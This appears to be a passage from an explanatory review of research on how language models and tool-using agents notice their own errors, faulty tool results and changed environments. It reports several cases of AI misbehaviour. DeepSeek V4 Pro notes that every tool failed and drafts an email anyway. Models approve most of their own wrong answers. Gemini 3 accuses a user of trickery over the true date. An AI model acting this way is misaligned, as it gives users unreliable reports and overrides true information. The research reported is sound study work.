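The biological findings do not transfer to language models in the same way. Stimulation experiments show that the cingulate cortex contributes to switching in macaques, and the slow beta rhythm follows belief in people, but neither result is a reason to expect a corresponding part or signal in a language model. A model that switches tools at the right moments also may not be weighing its confidence. It could have learned a fixed habit, such as checking the source after two failures. The monkey experiment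 suggests a way to distinguish these possibilities, which is to vary the difficulty of the agent's own step, keep the tool's reliability constant, and see whether the agent blames the tool more readily after failing at something easy.

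## How language models detect mistakes in their own answers

An agent that reports a wrong total of 505 usually gets no feedback, so it has to notice the mistake itself. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) reviews evidence that people often notice their own errors without feedback. Whether a language model can do the same depends on what its confidence is based on.

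### First-order and second-order confidence

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, work out what a system needs in order to conclude that it has made an error. Suppose dots move left or right equally often, and an observer receives a noisy sample of evidence, X. The sample averages −1 for leftward motion and +1 for rightward motion, with a standard deviation of 1. The observer answers "right" if X is above zero and "left" otherwise. In a first-order model, the same X also determines confidence, and Bayes' rule gives

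P(right, given X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2X))

If X is 1, the observer answers "right" with confidence 0.88. If X is 0.05, it still answers "right", but with confidence of only 0.52. Its confidence can never fall below 0.5, so a first-order observer can be unsure of its answer but can't conclude that the answer is probably wrong. This is because any X that favoured "left" would also have changed the answer to "left".

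To reach that conclusion, the observer needs evidence that did not determine the answer. In what Fleming and Daw call a postdecisional model, more evidence arrives after the choice. If X is 0.3, the observer answers "right" with confidence 0.65. If a new sample of −1.3 then arrives, the two add up to −1, and confidence in that answer drops to 0.12.

In a second-order model, one sample drives the choice and another, partly independent sample informs the confidence. The evaluator has access to the chosen answer but not to the sample behind it, as when one person judges another's answer. If the two samples have independent noise and the chooser is correct 84% of the time, an evaluator's sample of −1 alone gives "right" a probability of 0.12. Because a fairly reliable chooser answered "right", the probability rises to 0.42. This is still below one half, so the evaluator rates the answer as probably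 wrong.

The evaluator detects fewer errors when the two samples share more noise. If the samples are identical, the model is first-order again. Fleming and Daw also predict that people will distinguish their right answers from wrong ones better if they rate their confidence after answering rather than before, because the answer itself is informative. An anagram experiment, which they learned of after making the prediction, found this effect.

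The closest thing to X in a language model is the probability it gives to the tokens, or pieces of words, in its answer. With greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token, so no alternative has a higher probability than the chosen token. That probability may still be low, since there are thousands of alternatives. A low probability can therefore indicate that an answer is risky, but not that a different answer would be better.

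### Asking a model to check its own answers

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether a language model has anything beyond this first-order signal. In their main experiment, they gave 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model first gave a short answer without any reasoning and chose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a new prompt, they showed it the question and its answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. In a last prompt, they added the model's verdict and asked what it believed the correct answer to be.

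Gemma got 75.5% of the questions right at the first attempt. When checking its answers, it approved 98% of the correct ones but also 68% of the wrong ones. The researchers calculated a d' of 1.67 and a criterion of −1.34. They treated "yes, correct" as the response of interest, so the negative criterion means a strong leaning towards approval. In the fare example, where the response of interest was a flag, the same leaning would give a criterion of +1.34.

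These percentages imply that Gemma rejected about 570 of roughly 1,770 wrong answers and about 110 correct ones, so about five in six of its rejections were right. Its approvals were much less informative, because about 82% of the answers it approved were correct, compared with 75.5% of all its answers.

Accuracy rose to 79.2% on the second attempt. The model used greedy decoding throughout, so the gain did not come from random sampling. The first prompt had forbidden reasoning, but the second answers often contained some, so part of the gain may come from that extra reasoning instead of the check.

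The researchers then asked what the verdicts depended on. Token probability predicted whether the first answer was correct (AUROC 0.76) about as well as stated confidence did (0.74). Among the wrong answers, however, stated confidence predicted which ones the model would reject (0.737), while token probability did not (0.481). The verdicts must therefore depend on something other than the strength of the original choice, which rules out a purely first-order account. A postdecisional account remains possible, because the model may gather more evidence when it reads its finished answer.

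To look for this other signal, Kumaran and colleagues examined the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token as the model processes text. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the verdict from the activations at the line break just after the answer. Activations at each token depend only on the text so far, so these could not reflect the later request to check the answer. The probe still predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, so the model had already formed most of its evaluation before it was asked for one. The best prediction from stated confidence, token probability and the answer's actual correctness had an AUROC of 0.908. Among wrong answers the gap was wider, at 0.958 for the probe against 0.715.

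To test whether the probe had only picked up how hard each question was, the researchers asked the model every question 20 more times to estimate how reliably it knew each answer, then trained a second probe to predict that reliability. The two probes used almost unrelated activation patterns, with a cosine similarity of 0.007, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same pattern.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the model's activations to test whether it uses this information. On 1,000 questions, they replaced the model's representation of its answer with an average. This cut the model's sensitivity to its errors (d') from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in one middle layer, raised d' to 0.89. Removing only the line break's activations had no effect, apparently because the last token of the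 answer carries the same information. The probe could also predict the verdict from some later tokens, but restoring the activations there did not restore detection.

Detecting an error was easier than fixing it. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had approved, but in both groups only about a third of the changed answers became correct. Among the 856 wrong answers it changed, stated confidence and the other observable signals together predicted which changes would succeed no better than chance (0.475), while the probe did better (0.614).

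This result is weak, and a control experiment makes it look weaker. A classifier given only the wording and length of the question and answer scored 0.585 at predicting whether second answers were correct, although Kumaran and colleagues found that these features added nothing to the observable signals. The evidence is stronger in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, where the probe scored 0.774 and the observable signals scored 0.568.

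The trivia questions involve no tools and no chain of reasoning, so the wrong answers are recall errors. The signal at the line break indicates that an answer is probably wrong, but the experiment did not test whether it also indicates why. The researchers repeated the experiment with a task that involves more inference, in which the model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The signal for detecting errors carried over between the two tasks, while the patterns that predicted successful changes were specific to each. Because the signal works equally well for failures of recall and of inference, it seems to indicate error in general rather than a particular cause.

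### The same mistake in the user's turn or the model's own

Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that the experimenters supplied as "the candidate's answer" than at rejecting its own. Its d' was 2.57 for plausible wrong answers and 5.08 for absurd ones, and it was less biased towards approval. A model's own wrong answers are the ones it gave the highest probability, and they may be harder to recognise as wrong, so this result doesn't show that models judge their own answers more leniently. A fair comparison would present the same wrong answers both as the model's own and as the candidate's.

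*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) compares how models respond to the same error in a user's message and in their own reply. In one example, a user asks for the sum of 1 and 1, and the false statement "The answer is 3" appears either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. The two versions differ only in the marker that shows whose turn it is. The model corrects the error when it is in the user's message, but ends its reply without a correction when the error is in the reply itself.

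Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's turn) / (share corrected in the user's turn)

A model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's turn and 20% of those in its own has a blind spot of 75%. A model that corrects 8% and 2% has the same blind spot, so the figure does not measure how well a model corrects errors overall. It is zero if the model corrects errors in both turns equally often, and negative if it corrects more of the errors in its own turn.

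The benchmark has 286 trivial questions with planted wrong answers, 1,313 school maths problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 harder problems with errors from real model solutions. Tsui tested 14 open non-reasoning models, which had not been trained to write out long reasoning before answering. Their average blind spot was 64.5%. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

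Tsui calls errors "external" when they appear in the user's turn, even though they are not errors about the world. "The answer is 3" is the same false sum in either turn, and no tool has failed and no rule has changed. The blind spot therefore doesn't measure whether a model can tell a bad input from a bad reasoning step. It may still matter for agents, because tool results also arrive outside the model's own turn, but Tsui did not test them.

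It is also unclear whether it matters more who wrote an answer or where it appears, and Tsui notes that this design can't separate the two. Kumaran and colleagues' main experiment labelled the answer as the model's own but placed it in a prompt. Gemma still approved 68% of its wrong answers, so moving an answer out of the model's turn does not by itself make its errors easy for the model to detect.

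When Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy rose from 0.567 to 0.902, close to the 0.908 of DeepSeek-R1, a related reasoning model. The models therefore already had the ability to correct these errors but weren't using it. However, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so there are no correct answers on which to measure false alarms. The results can't be used to tell whether "Wait" makes a model better at recognising errors or only more likely to doubt whatever it has written.

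Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five datasets that developers use to teach models to follow instructions, the typical example contains no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. The model improved on mathematical problems even though more than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so it had probably learned a habit of correction instead of new facts. Reasoning models had small or negative blind spots.

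In two of the models, Tsui also found that the activations for an error in the model's turn differed consistently from those for the same error in the user's turn. Shifting the activations towards those for the user's turn made the models correct more of the errors in their own turn. "Wait" hardly moves the activations in that direction, so it must work in some other way.

All these errors were planted. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, which shows that they had known enough to catch these mistakes but had not done so. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or had it and still failed to use it. Because the models caught so few, the 64.5% figure is not an estimate of how many everyday mistakes they could fix.

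In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose a mathematical cause for the blind spot. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and multiply the effects of each generation step on it. When the resulting matrix is applied repeatedly, the disturbance grows if the matrix's spectral radius, ρ, is above 1 and fades if ρ is below 1. According to their theorem, a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1. A word such as "Wait" should restore correction if its relative effect on the internal state exceeds (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

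The two parts of this theory conflict. To explain the effect of "Wait", Petrova and Vejsiu use a ρ of 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.026, but by their own theorem a model with that ρ has no blind spot to remove. Where a blind spot exists, the threshold is zero or negative, and they call that threshold vacuous. They also assume that a model's own error disturbs its internal state while a user's error arrives as fixed text, but in Tsui's benchmark the experimenter inserted both errors as fixed text. Tsui's training experiment is better evidence about the cause than the spectral account, which is only a proposal.

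### Confidence at the step where reasoning goes wrong

Tests that use planted errors or finished answers don't show whether a model notices a mistake as it makes one. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) asked four small open models to solve maths problems step by step. After each step, the model gave one percentage for its confidence in that step and another for its confidence that everything so far was right. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, then located the first wrong step without seeing these percentages. Its choice matched a blind manual check in 28 of 30 solutions. The analysis covered 2,017 solutions containing an error, all on problems that the same model sometimes solved.

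The models' stated confidence hardly changed when they made a mistake. At the first wrong step, each model's average confidence that everything so far was right was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. Llama's confidence also fell that much at 4.1% of comparable correct steps, so the 8.7% overstates how well it detected errors.

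Theron counted every step from the first error onwards as off track, so later steps are more likely to be off track, and the step's number alone gives an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74. An ordinary AUROC would therefore be misleading, so Theron compared only steps at the same position. In that comparison, stated confidence scored between 0.500 and 0.561, close to chance.

Asking for two percentages could in principle have separated bad inputs from bad steps. After a first error, a model often continues with valid steps from a false value, as the agent with the false fare does when it correctly adds 95 to 410. It should then have high confidence in the current step and low confidence in the solution so far. But the models seem to have given almost the same number twice. At the first wrong step, where both percentages should have dropped, they differed by less than half a point on average. Confidence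 in the solution so far also did not decline as steps accumulated. If a model is 95% sure of each of four steps, assuming the earlier ones are right, it should be only 81% sure of all four. At the first wrong step, Qwen's confidence in the solution so far was about nine points higher than the product of its step confidences.

Theron then set both percentages to 95% in one condition and 10% in another, and had the model continue from its wrong step. Theron made the same edits to correct solutions to measure the harm from a false alarm.

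| Model | Confidence in the solution at the first wrong step | AUROC at the same position | Errors corrected with 95% → 10% inserted | Correct solutions kept with 95% → 10% inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.1% | 0.537 | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 0.561 | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.2% | 0.525 | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 0.500 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% |

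All four models corrected more errors when the inserted confidence score was low, although the score didn't indicate what was wrong. Phi-4 improved the most, but its results are based on only 25 problems. Adding an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence was below 50% raised the correction rate to between 32.5% and 38.5% in every model except Mistral.

Doubt also made the models abandon correct work, so whether it helps overall depends on how often the step it follows is wrong. For Llama, doubt raises correction by 10.2 points after an error but loses 13.0 points after a correct step. It therefore helps only if more than 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%, of the doubted steps are wrong. For Qwen the threshold is 36%. The models' own confidence can't be used to decide which steps to doubt, because it barely distinguishes wrong steps from right ones. The losses after correct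 steps also suggest caution about Tsui's result with "Wait", which was measured only after errors.

Theron and Kumaran et al. both tested Qwen2.5 7B and got very different results. The model detected its wrong trivia answers with a d' of 1.63, but its confidence during a maths solution was close to useless. The trivia task tested recall instead of reasoning, and the model judged a finished answer with a yes or no instead of giving a percentage as it worked. Any of these differences might explain the gap, and no experiment here varied them one at a time.

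Signals inside the models are slightly more informative than the confidence percentages they state. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*, computed six measures from the token probabilities and activations of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and compared them with labels for whether each step was right. Most AUROCs lay between 0.5 and 0.7 and tended to fall on harder problems. For Mistral, the AUROC of one measure, entropy, fell from 0.72 on school arithmetic to 0.54 on the hardest problems. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Another model labeled the steps, so some labels may be wrong.

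Reasoning models often go back over their work, but they can still fail to correct early mistakes. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how one small reasoning model, with 1.5 billion parameters, failed at competition maths. More than 85% of its failures began in the first 30% of the reasoning. Entropy rose sharply where the reasoning first went wrong, but the model usually continued with steps that were coherent in themselves and built on the mistake. Failed attempts were much longer than successful ones, so the extra reasoning did little to correct them.

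When Zhu and colleagues restarted the model several times from the last valid step, at least one new attempt reached the right answer in more than 20% of the failed cases. This suggests the model could have solved those problems, though some successes may be luck because it had several attempts. The study can't show how often the model catches its own errors, because it counted a step as invalid only if the error prevented a correct final answer, which excludes mistakes the model noticed and fixed.

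*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does include cases where the model recovers from an error. The researchers plant an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in a model's reasoning and let it continue. They then check both the reasoning and the final answer for correctness, because a model may reach the correct answer without visibly fixing its reasoning. As in Tsui's benchmark, the model did not make the error itself.

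### Whether language models have metacognition

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) write that language models "lack metacognition entirely". They argue that models have no internal monitor for uncertainty or error, and that a phrase such as "I'm not sure" is only a linguistic construction. They also argue that a model can't withhold judgement, because it must always predict a next token. They base these arguments on how language models work and report no experiment of their own.

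They use "metacognition" to mean a process that supervises judgement. It tracks uncertainty, prompts a person to double-check or look for more information, and lets them suspend belief when they don't know. They add that in people it also responds to the social setting and the stakes. Ma and colleagues use the word in a much weaker sense, requiring only that a model's internal states carry some information about whether a step is right. Kumaran and colleagues' second-order confidence lies between the two. It requires an evaluation that is partly independent of the answer and that influences what the model then says about that answer.

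The disagreement is therefore partly about the word and partly about facts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that nothing inside a model distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. Kumaran and colleagues found a signal that imperfectly distinguishes right from wrong trivia answers, and their interventions showed that the model's verdict depends on it. The argument from next-token prediction is also weak, because a model can output "no" or "I don't know" too. Gemma output "no" for about a third of its wrong answers. But Theron's results fit the sceptical description well, since those models' stated confidence stayed near certainty as their reasoning went wrong.

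A supervising process should also start without a request. Kumaran and colleagues prompted Gemma to check its first answer and to give a second one, and the last prompt repeated Gemma's verdict, which encouraged the model to act on it. Reasoning models offer better evidence of unprompted checking. Tsui found that when several of them continued from an error planted in their own turn, their most common first word was a correction marker such as "Wait". This would count as monitoring if the models wrote these markers more often after errors than after correct steps, but Tsui's benchmark can't show this because it contains only errors.

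## How agents notice faulty tools and changed environments

A false fare can come from a single bad result or from a lasting change. The fare tool might return 410 once because of a stale cache, then 510 on every later call. Or the airline might move its fares to a new system, so the old tool returns outdated prices after that. Both are world errors, but the lasting change misleads the agent every time it relies on the tool.

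A single bad result conflicts with something else in the agent's record of calls and results, such as the result of a second call to the same tool. After a lasting change, however, a second call returns the same outdated result, such as an old price, and seems to confirm the first. To notice the change, the agent has to compare results from before and after it, or consult a source that the change did not affect.

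Even when a tool visibly fails, one failure rarely shows whether the problem is temporary or permanent. Suppose a working tool fails at random on 5% of calls, and there is a 1% chance that it has stopped working for good. After one failed call, the chance of a permanent failure is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%. After two in a row, it is about 80%. A sensible agent would therefore retry once and look for another tool if the retry also failed. People make a similar inference when they decide whether a rule has changed.

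This calculation assumes that the agent knows the call failed. The agent knows this after a loud fault, in which the tool returns an explicit error message. In a quiet fault, the tool returns a plausible wrong value, and the agent has to judge for itself whether the value is correct.

### Loud and quiet faults

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often agents notice each kind of fault. The experiment used 24 multi-step tasks, such as managing files, trading shares and booking travel, from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated tools run as real programs. In each trial, a layer of code between the agent and its tools injected one fault on the first suitable tool call after a set point in the conversation.

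Three of the four faults were loud: a timeout, a tool that disappeared, and a renamed parameter that made the tool reject the call. The quiet fault corrupted a result but kept its format, for example by dropping an item from a list or shifting a number by 20% to 60%. A fare of 410 instead of 510 would be a shift of about 20%. Kraishan also included a fifth, clean condition with no injected fault.

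Kraishan ran 1,920 trials with six models and excluded 226 in which the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent did not call the affected tool. Another language model then read one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This model was not told which condition the trial belonged to, and it agreed with a human coder on 85.9% of the 92 trials that both judged.

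| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent reported a problem | d' compared with clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit error (loud fault) | 936 | 91.3% | 1.98 |
| A plausible wrong value (quiet fault) | 374 | 58.8% | 0.84 |
| A normal result (no fault injected) | 306 | 26.8% | |

Kraishan does not report the d' values in the last column, which are calculated here from the pooled rates. Loud faults give z(91.3%) − z(26.8%) = 1.36 + 0.62 = 1.98, and quiet faults give 0.22 + 0.62 = 0.84. These values are approximate because the rates combine six models that may have different criteria. For example, in the earlier table of flagged fares, the even-handed and suspicious agents had a d' of 1.99 and 2.05, but pooling their flags gives a hit rate of 91% and a false alarm rate of 33%, for a d' of 1.78.

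The three loud faults had detection rates within one percentage point of each other, although they called for different responses. Timeouts and quiet faults occurred at the same median step, so timing probably doesn't explain the difference in their detection rates. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message more than to the content of a result. Some quiet faults may also have been impossible to catch. An agent that sees a fare of 410 for the first time may have no reason to doubt it, so the highest achievable detection rate is unknown.

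The 26.8% in the clean condition is also not a pure false alarm rate, because it can include correct reports of real problems. The simulated environments produce real errors of their own, such as a failed login or an insufficient balance. When the call that Kraishan examined in a clean trial returned one of these errors, agents correctly acknowledged it 90% of the time. The 26.8% comes only from trials in which that call succeeded, but a successful call can still reveal a problem. For example, an agent may check an account and correctly report that it holds too little money.

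Agents presumably report unrelated problems in the quiet-fault trials too. If they would have done so in 26.8% of those trials without the corruption, then the corruption itself prompted a report in only about 44% of the remaining trials ((58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8)).

### Reasoning models and reminders to check

The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same family: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3. On the same tasks and faults, the reasoning models detected faults less often, by 9.3 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. How often they recovered did not differ significantly. Qwen3 was the only family in which the differences in detection and next action were both statistically reliable.

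Part of this contrast could come from how Kraishan measured detection. The judge counted only what an agent wrote, so an agent that silently noticed a fault and worked around it would be scored as missing the fault but changing its plan. The comparison also covers only trials with a fault, and without false alarm rates from trials with no fault, it can't show whether the reasoning models were less sensitive to faults or only less ready to report them.

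Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a clean run by the same model. Two clean runs matched only 63.3% of the time, which is the baseline. Recovery was 39.9% when a tool disappeared and 60.4% after a quiet fault. This measure would count the failure in the fare task as a recovery, because an agent that reads a false fare and tells the traveller 505 has changed nothing in the booking system.

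Kraishan also instructed the two Claude models to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was as expected. The models detected 60.6% of quiet faults without this instruction and 59.6% with it, and their false alarm rate did not change significantly. In an earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues, which Kraishan cites, a short warning helped models detect silent errors. Those models judged a single output on request, while Kraishan's agents had to notice a problem in the middle of a task.

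All six models are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, and DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025. Newer models may notice more faults, but a test of more recent ones found that they too notice clearly signaled faults more often than silent ones.

### Temporary and permanent faults

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools. Each fault is either loud or quiet and either temporary or permanent. A temporary fault affects only the first call, so the agent can retry. If the fault is permanent, the agent must use another tool or, if there is none, stop and report the problem. An agent recovers if it responds as the fault requires.

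They tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives average recovery rates when the prompt warned that tools might fail. The rates for quiet faults are calculated as the rates for loud faults minus the reported gaps.

| | Loud fault | Quiet fault |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 81.4% | 27.7% |
| Permanent | 38.1% | 17.6% |

Agents recovered from most temporary loud faults, which need only a retry. Recovery was 54 points lower for quiet faults than for loud ones when the fault was temporary, and 21 points lower when it was permanent. The gap is smaller for permanent faults partly because agents recovered from few of them even when they were loud.

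Unlike Kraishan's instruction, the warning helped. With temporary quiet faults, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's task success from 6.75% to 43.25% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.75% to 27.75%. Both rates were still far below the models' success rates without faults, which were above 70%.

Several differences could explain why this prompt worked. Kraishan's instruction was only to check, whereas the ToolMaze prompt listed what to look for, such as missing fields and unreasonable values, and described what to do if a step could not be completed. Many of the ToolMaze faults should also be easier to recognise, because they include physically impossible values and irrelevant replies. Zhu and colleagues describe using the warning only in runs with a fault, so the improvement doesn't show how often the warning would make agents reject good data.

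Larger models were better at ordinary tasks, but not much better at recovering from faults. Among the six models with public weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.85 points in task success without faults and 4.88 points in recovery. This trend comes from comparing a few different models, so factors other than size may have contributed.

### Checking results outside the model

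Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, used a program separate from the agent to detect faulty tool results. The program learns rules such as "a price is always positive" from earlier fault-free runs and checks every tool result against them. If a result breaks a rule, the program keeps the result but adds a notice that names the broken rule and lists other tools the agent could use.

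On 80 ToolMaze tasks with quiet faults, these notices raised the average completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. Two DeepSeek models with room for extended reasoning still benefited from the notices, completing 16.9% of tasks without them and 34.4% with them.

The list of tools seems to have mattered more than the warning. In a follow-up test, notices without the list did not change the completion rate, and restoring the list raised it by 11.4 points. The agents could already call every tool on the list, but they often failed to find a way around a fault even when the program had detected it for them.

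A program like this can find only faults that break one of its rules. It would catch a fare of −410 but not a wrong fare of 410. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested this limit with faults modelled on real incidents and written by someone who had not seen the rules. The program caught about 46% of them. With one of the models, it flagged 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 that were hidden in plausible text. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), another benchmark, also ties its faults to verified production failures or documented effects.

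Success rates alone can miss quiet faults. In the incident-based test, a corrupted value spread to later steps in roughly one in five of the runs where the researchers could trace it. About two thirds of those runs still passed.

### When the working tools change

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested whether agents notice a lasting change. Psychologists use "set-shifting" to mean abandoning a rule that has stopped working and adopting another. In the main experiment, an agent scheduled meetings with three groups of tools that differed only in their names and descriptions. Only one group worked at a time. Tools in the other two returned a bare failure message, so the agent could see that a call had failed, but it was not told when the working group changed.

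Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then copied the session into three branches. A started working again in the first, C worked for the first time in the second, and B kept working in the third, which served as a control with the same history but no change. After 25 more turns, the two branches with a change each split into three again, and those sessions ended at turn 90.

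Ye counted a turn as complete if the agent called at least one working tool and the necessary supporting tools, and took no forbidden action, such as sending an email without permission. Calls to failing tools did not count against the agent. A separate measure, the target share, is the fraction of the agent's calls to the three groups that went to the working group. Set-shifting accuracy, written Φ, is the product of the target shares from the periods after each scheduled change, so shares of 0.8 and 0.5 give a Φ of 0.4.

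The table compares the branch in which B kept working with the one in which C took over, based on 16 runs per model.

| Model | Calls to the working group, B continues → C takes over | Turns completed, B continues → C takes over |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% → 25% | 98% → 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86% → 40% | 94% → 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 70% → 23% | 80% → 39% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 40% → 17% | 100% → 60% |

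GPT-5.5 completed 87% of turns after C took over, but only a quarter of its calls went to C. In about half of those turns, it called tools from all three groups. An agent that called all three groups on every turn could complete every task, before and after every change, without learning which tools work. With one call to each group, its target share would always be one third, and its Φ after two scheduled changes would be 1/9, or 0.11. GPT-5.5 scored 0.14 on this branch.

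The control shows that GPT-5.5 had never settled on B, so its low share was not only a failure to notice the change. Although B had been working since turn 16, almost half of the model's calls went to groups that failed every time. Ye points out that redundant calls can be sensible when an agent can't be sure which tools are reliable. In this test, however, the working group never failed until the next change, so once an agent had found it, further calls to the others were wasted. An agent that tried both failing groups once and then stayed with C would have had a target share of about 93% over the 25 turns.

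DeepSeek V4 Pro tended to commit early to one group of tools. In one run, it used group A from the start and kept using it through both changes. At turn 41, it wrote "All failed" in its reasoning, then took a meeting time from a time-zone tool and drafted the email anyway. It did much the same for the rest of the 25 turns. The agent noticed individual failures but did not change its choice of tools in response.

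Ye also ran six replications with Claude Opus 4.8. After C became the reliable tool, the model completed 99% of turns and sent 34% of its calls to C. When A later became reliable again, the model sent 97% of its calls to A. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are the most capable models in this test, but both are older than the frontier models of late 2026.

In another variation, the failure message stated that the tool was temporarily unavailable. This hardly changed the accuracy of GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, though Ye ran only a few sessions. The bare failure messages therefore probably don't explain the results.

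An "adaptive" prompt had a much larger effect. It told agents to reuse the tool that had just succeeded, to switch to another group as soon as it failed, and to avoid mixing groups in one turn. GPT-5.5's average Φ rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo-V2.5 barely changed (0.13 to 0.15), and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite improved slightly (0.25 to 0.32).

This prompt gave the models the best strategy for the test, so the improvement shows that two of them could follow it, not that they could work out for themselves that the environment had changed. The same strategy would also work poorly with tools that sometimes fail at random. In the earlier hypothetical example, one failed call still left an 83% chance that the tool was working. Ye suggests adding random failures to future versions of the test, so that a single outcome no longer reveals a change.

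### Card-sorting tests

Ye based the test on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people match cards by colour, shape or number. They infer the rule from being told "correct" or "incorrect", and the rule changes without notice. Researchers have given language models text versions of the card test, with conflicting results.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 120 people over 64 rounds. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more correct matches than the people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as them. The four better models' mistakes came more often from applying the old rule than from unrelated errors, while people made unrelated errors more often.

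In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) found that six open models matched only 27% to 44% of cards correctly, compared with 70% to 80% for people in earlier studies. Always using the same rule would match about a third of cards correctly, because each of the three rules applied for about a third of the test. The models did not improve as they gained experience with a rule, and their accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

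These models had between 7 and 72 billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately did not prompt them to reason step by step. The presentation also differed, since Li and colleagues listed all previous choices and outcomes in each prompt, while de Langis and colleagues ran the test as a continuing chat. No experiment varied these factors separately, so the cause of the conflict is unclear.

More recent models do better. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They found that the best ones reached or exceeded the human range on text versions of the card test, though the human scores came from only 11 people. The models did worse when they saw the cards as images, although *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) had reported human-level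 results on a visual version. Weaker models made most of their errors on images after they had found the right rule, when they either drifted away from it or returned to one that the feedback had ruled out.

The instructions in both of the 2025 text studies warned that the rule could change, which makes the task easier. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability to having applied its current rule correctly and is then told "incorrect". If it had assigned a 10% probability to a rule change, the formula for attributing failures raises that probability to 92%. If it had no warning and started at 0.1%, the same feedback raises the probability to only 9%, and a second failure raises it to 91%. The standard task also has only three possible rules, so a model has few alternatives to try when the rule may have changed.

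Both studies included the warning, so it can't explain why their results differ. But agents usually get no notice that a tool might stop working, so a high score with the warning is limited evidence of how well they would do without it. Li and colleagues describe the best strategy as keeping a rule after positive feedback and switching after negative feedback, and Ye's adaptive prompt gave agents almost the same instruction. A model that has learned this habit can do well without working out why it failed.

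### Rejecting true information

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and reject a true observation because it conflicts with what it already believes. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release in November 2025, the model would not accept that the year was 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). Its training data ended in 2024, and at first it had no internet access. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model accused Karpathy of trickery and accepted the date only after it could retrieve current information.

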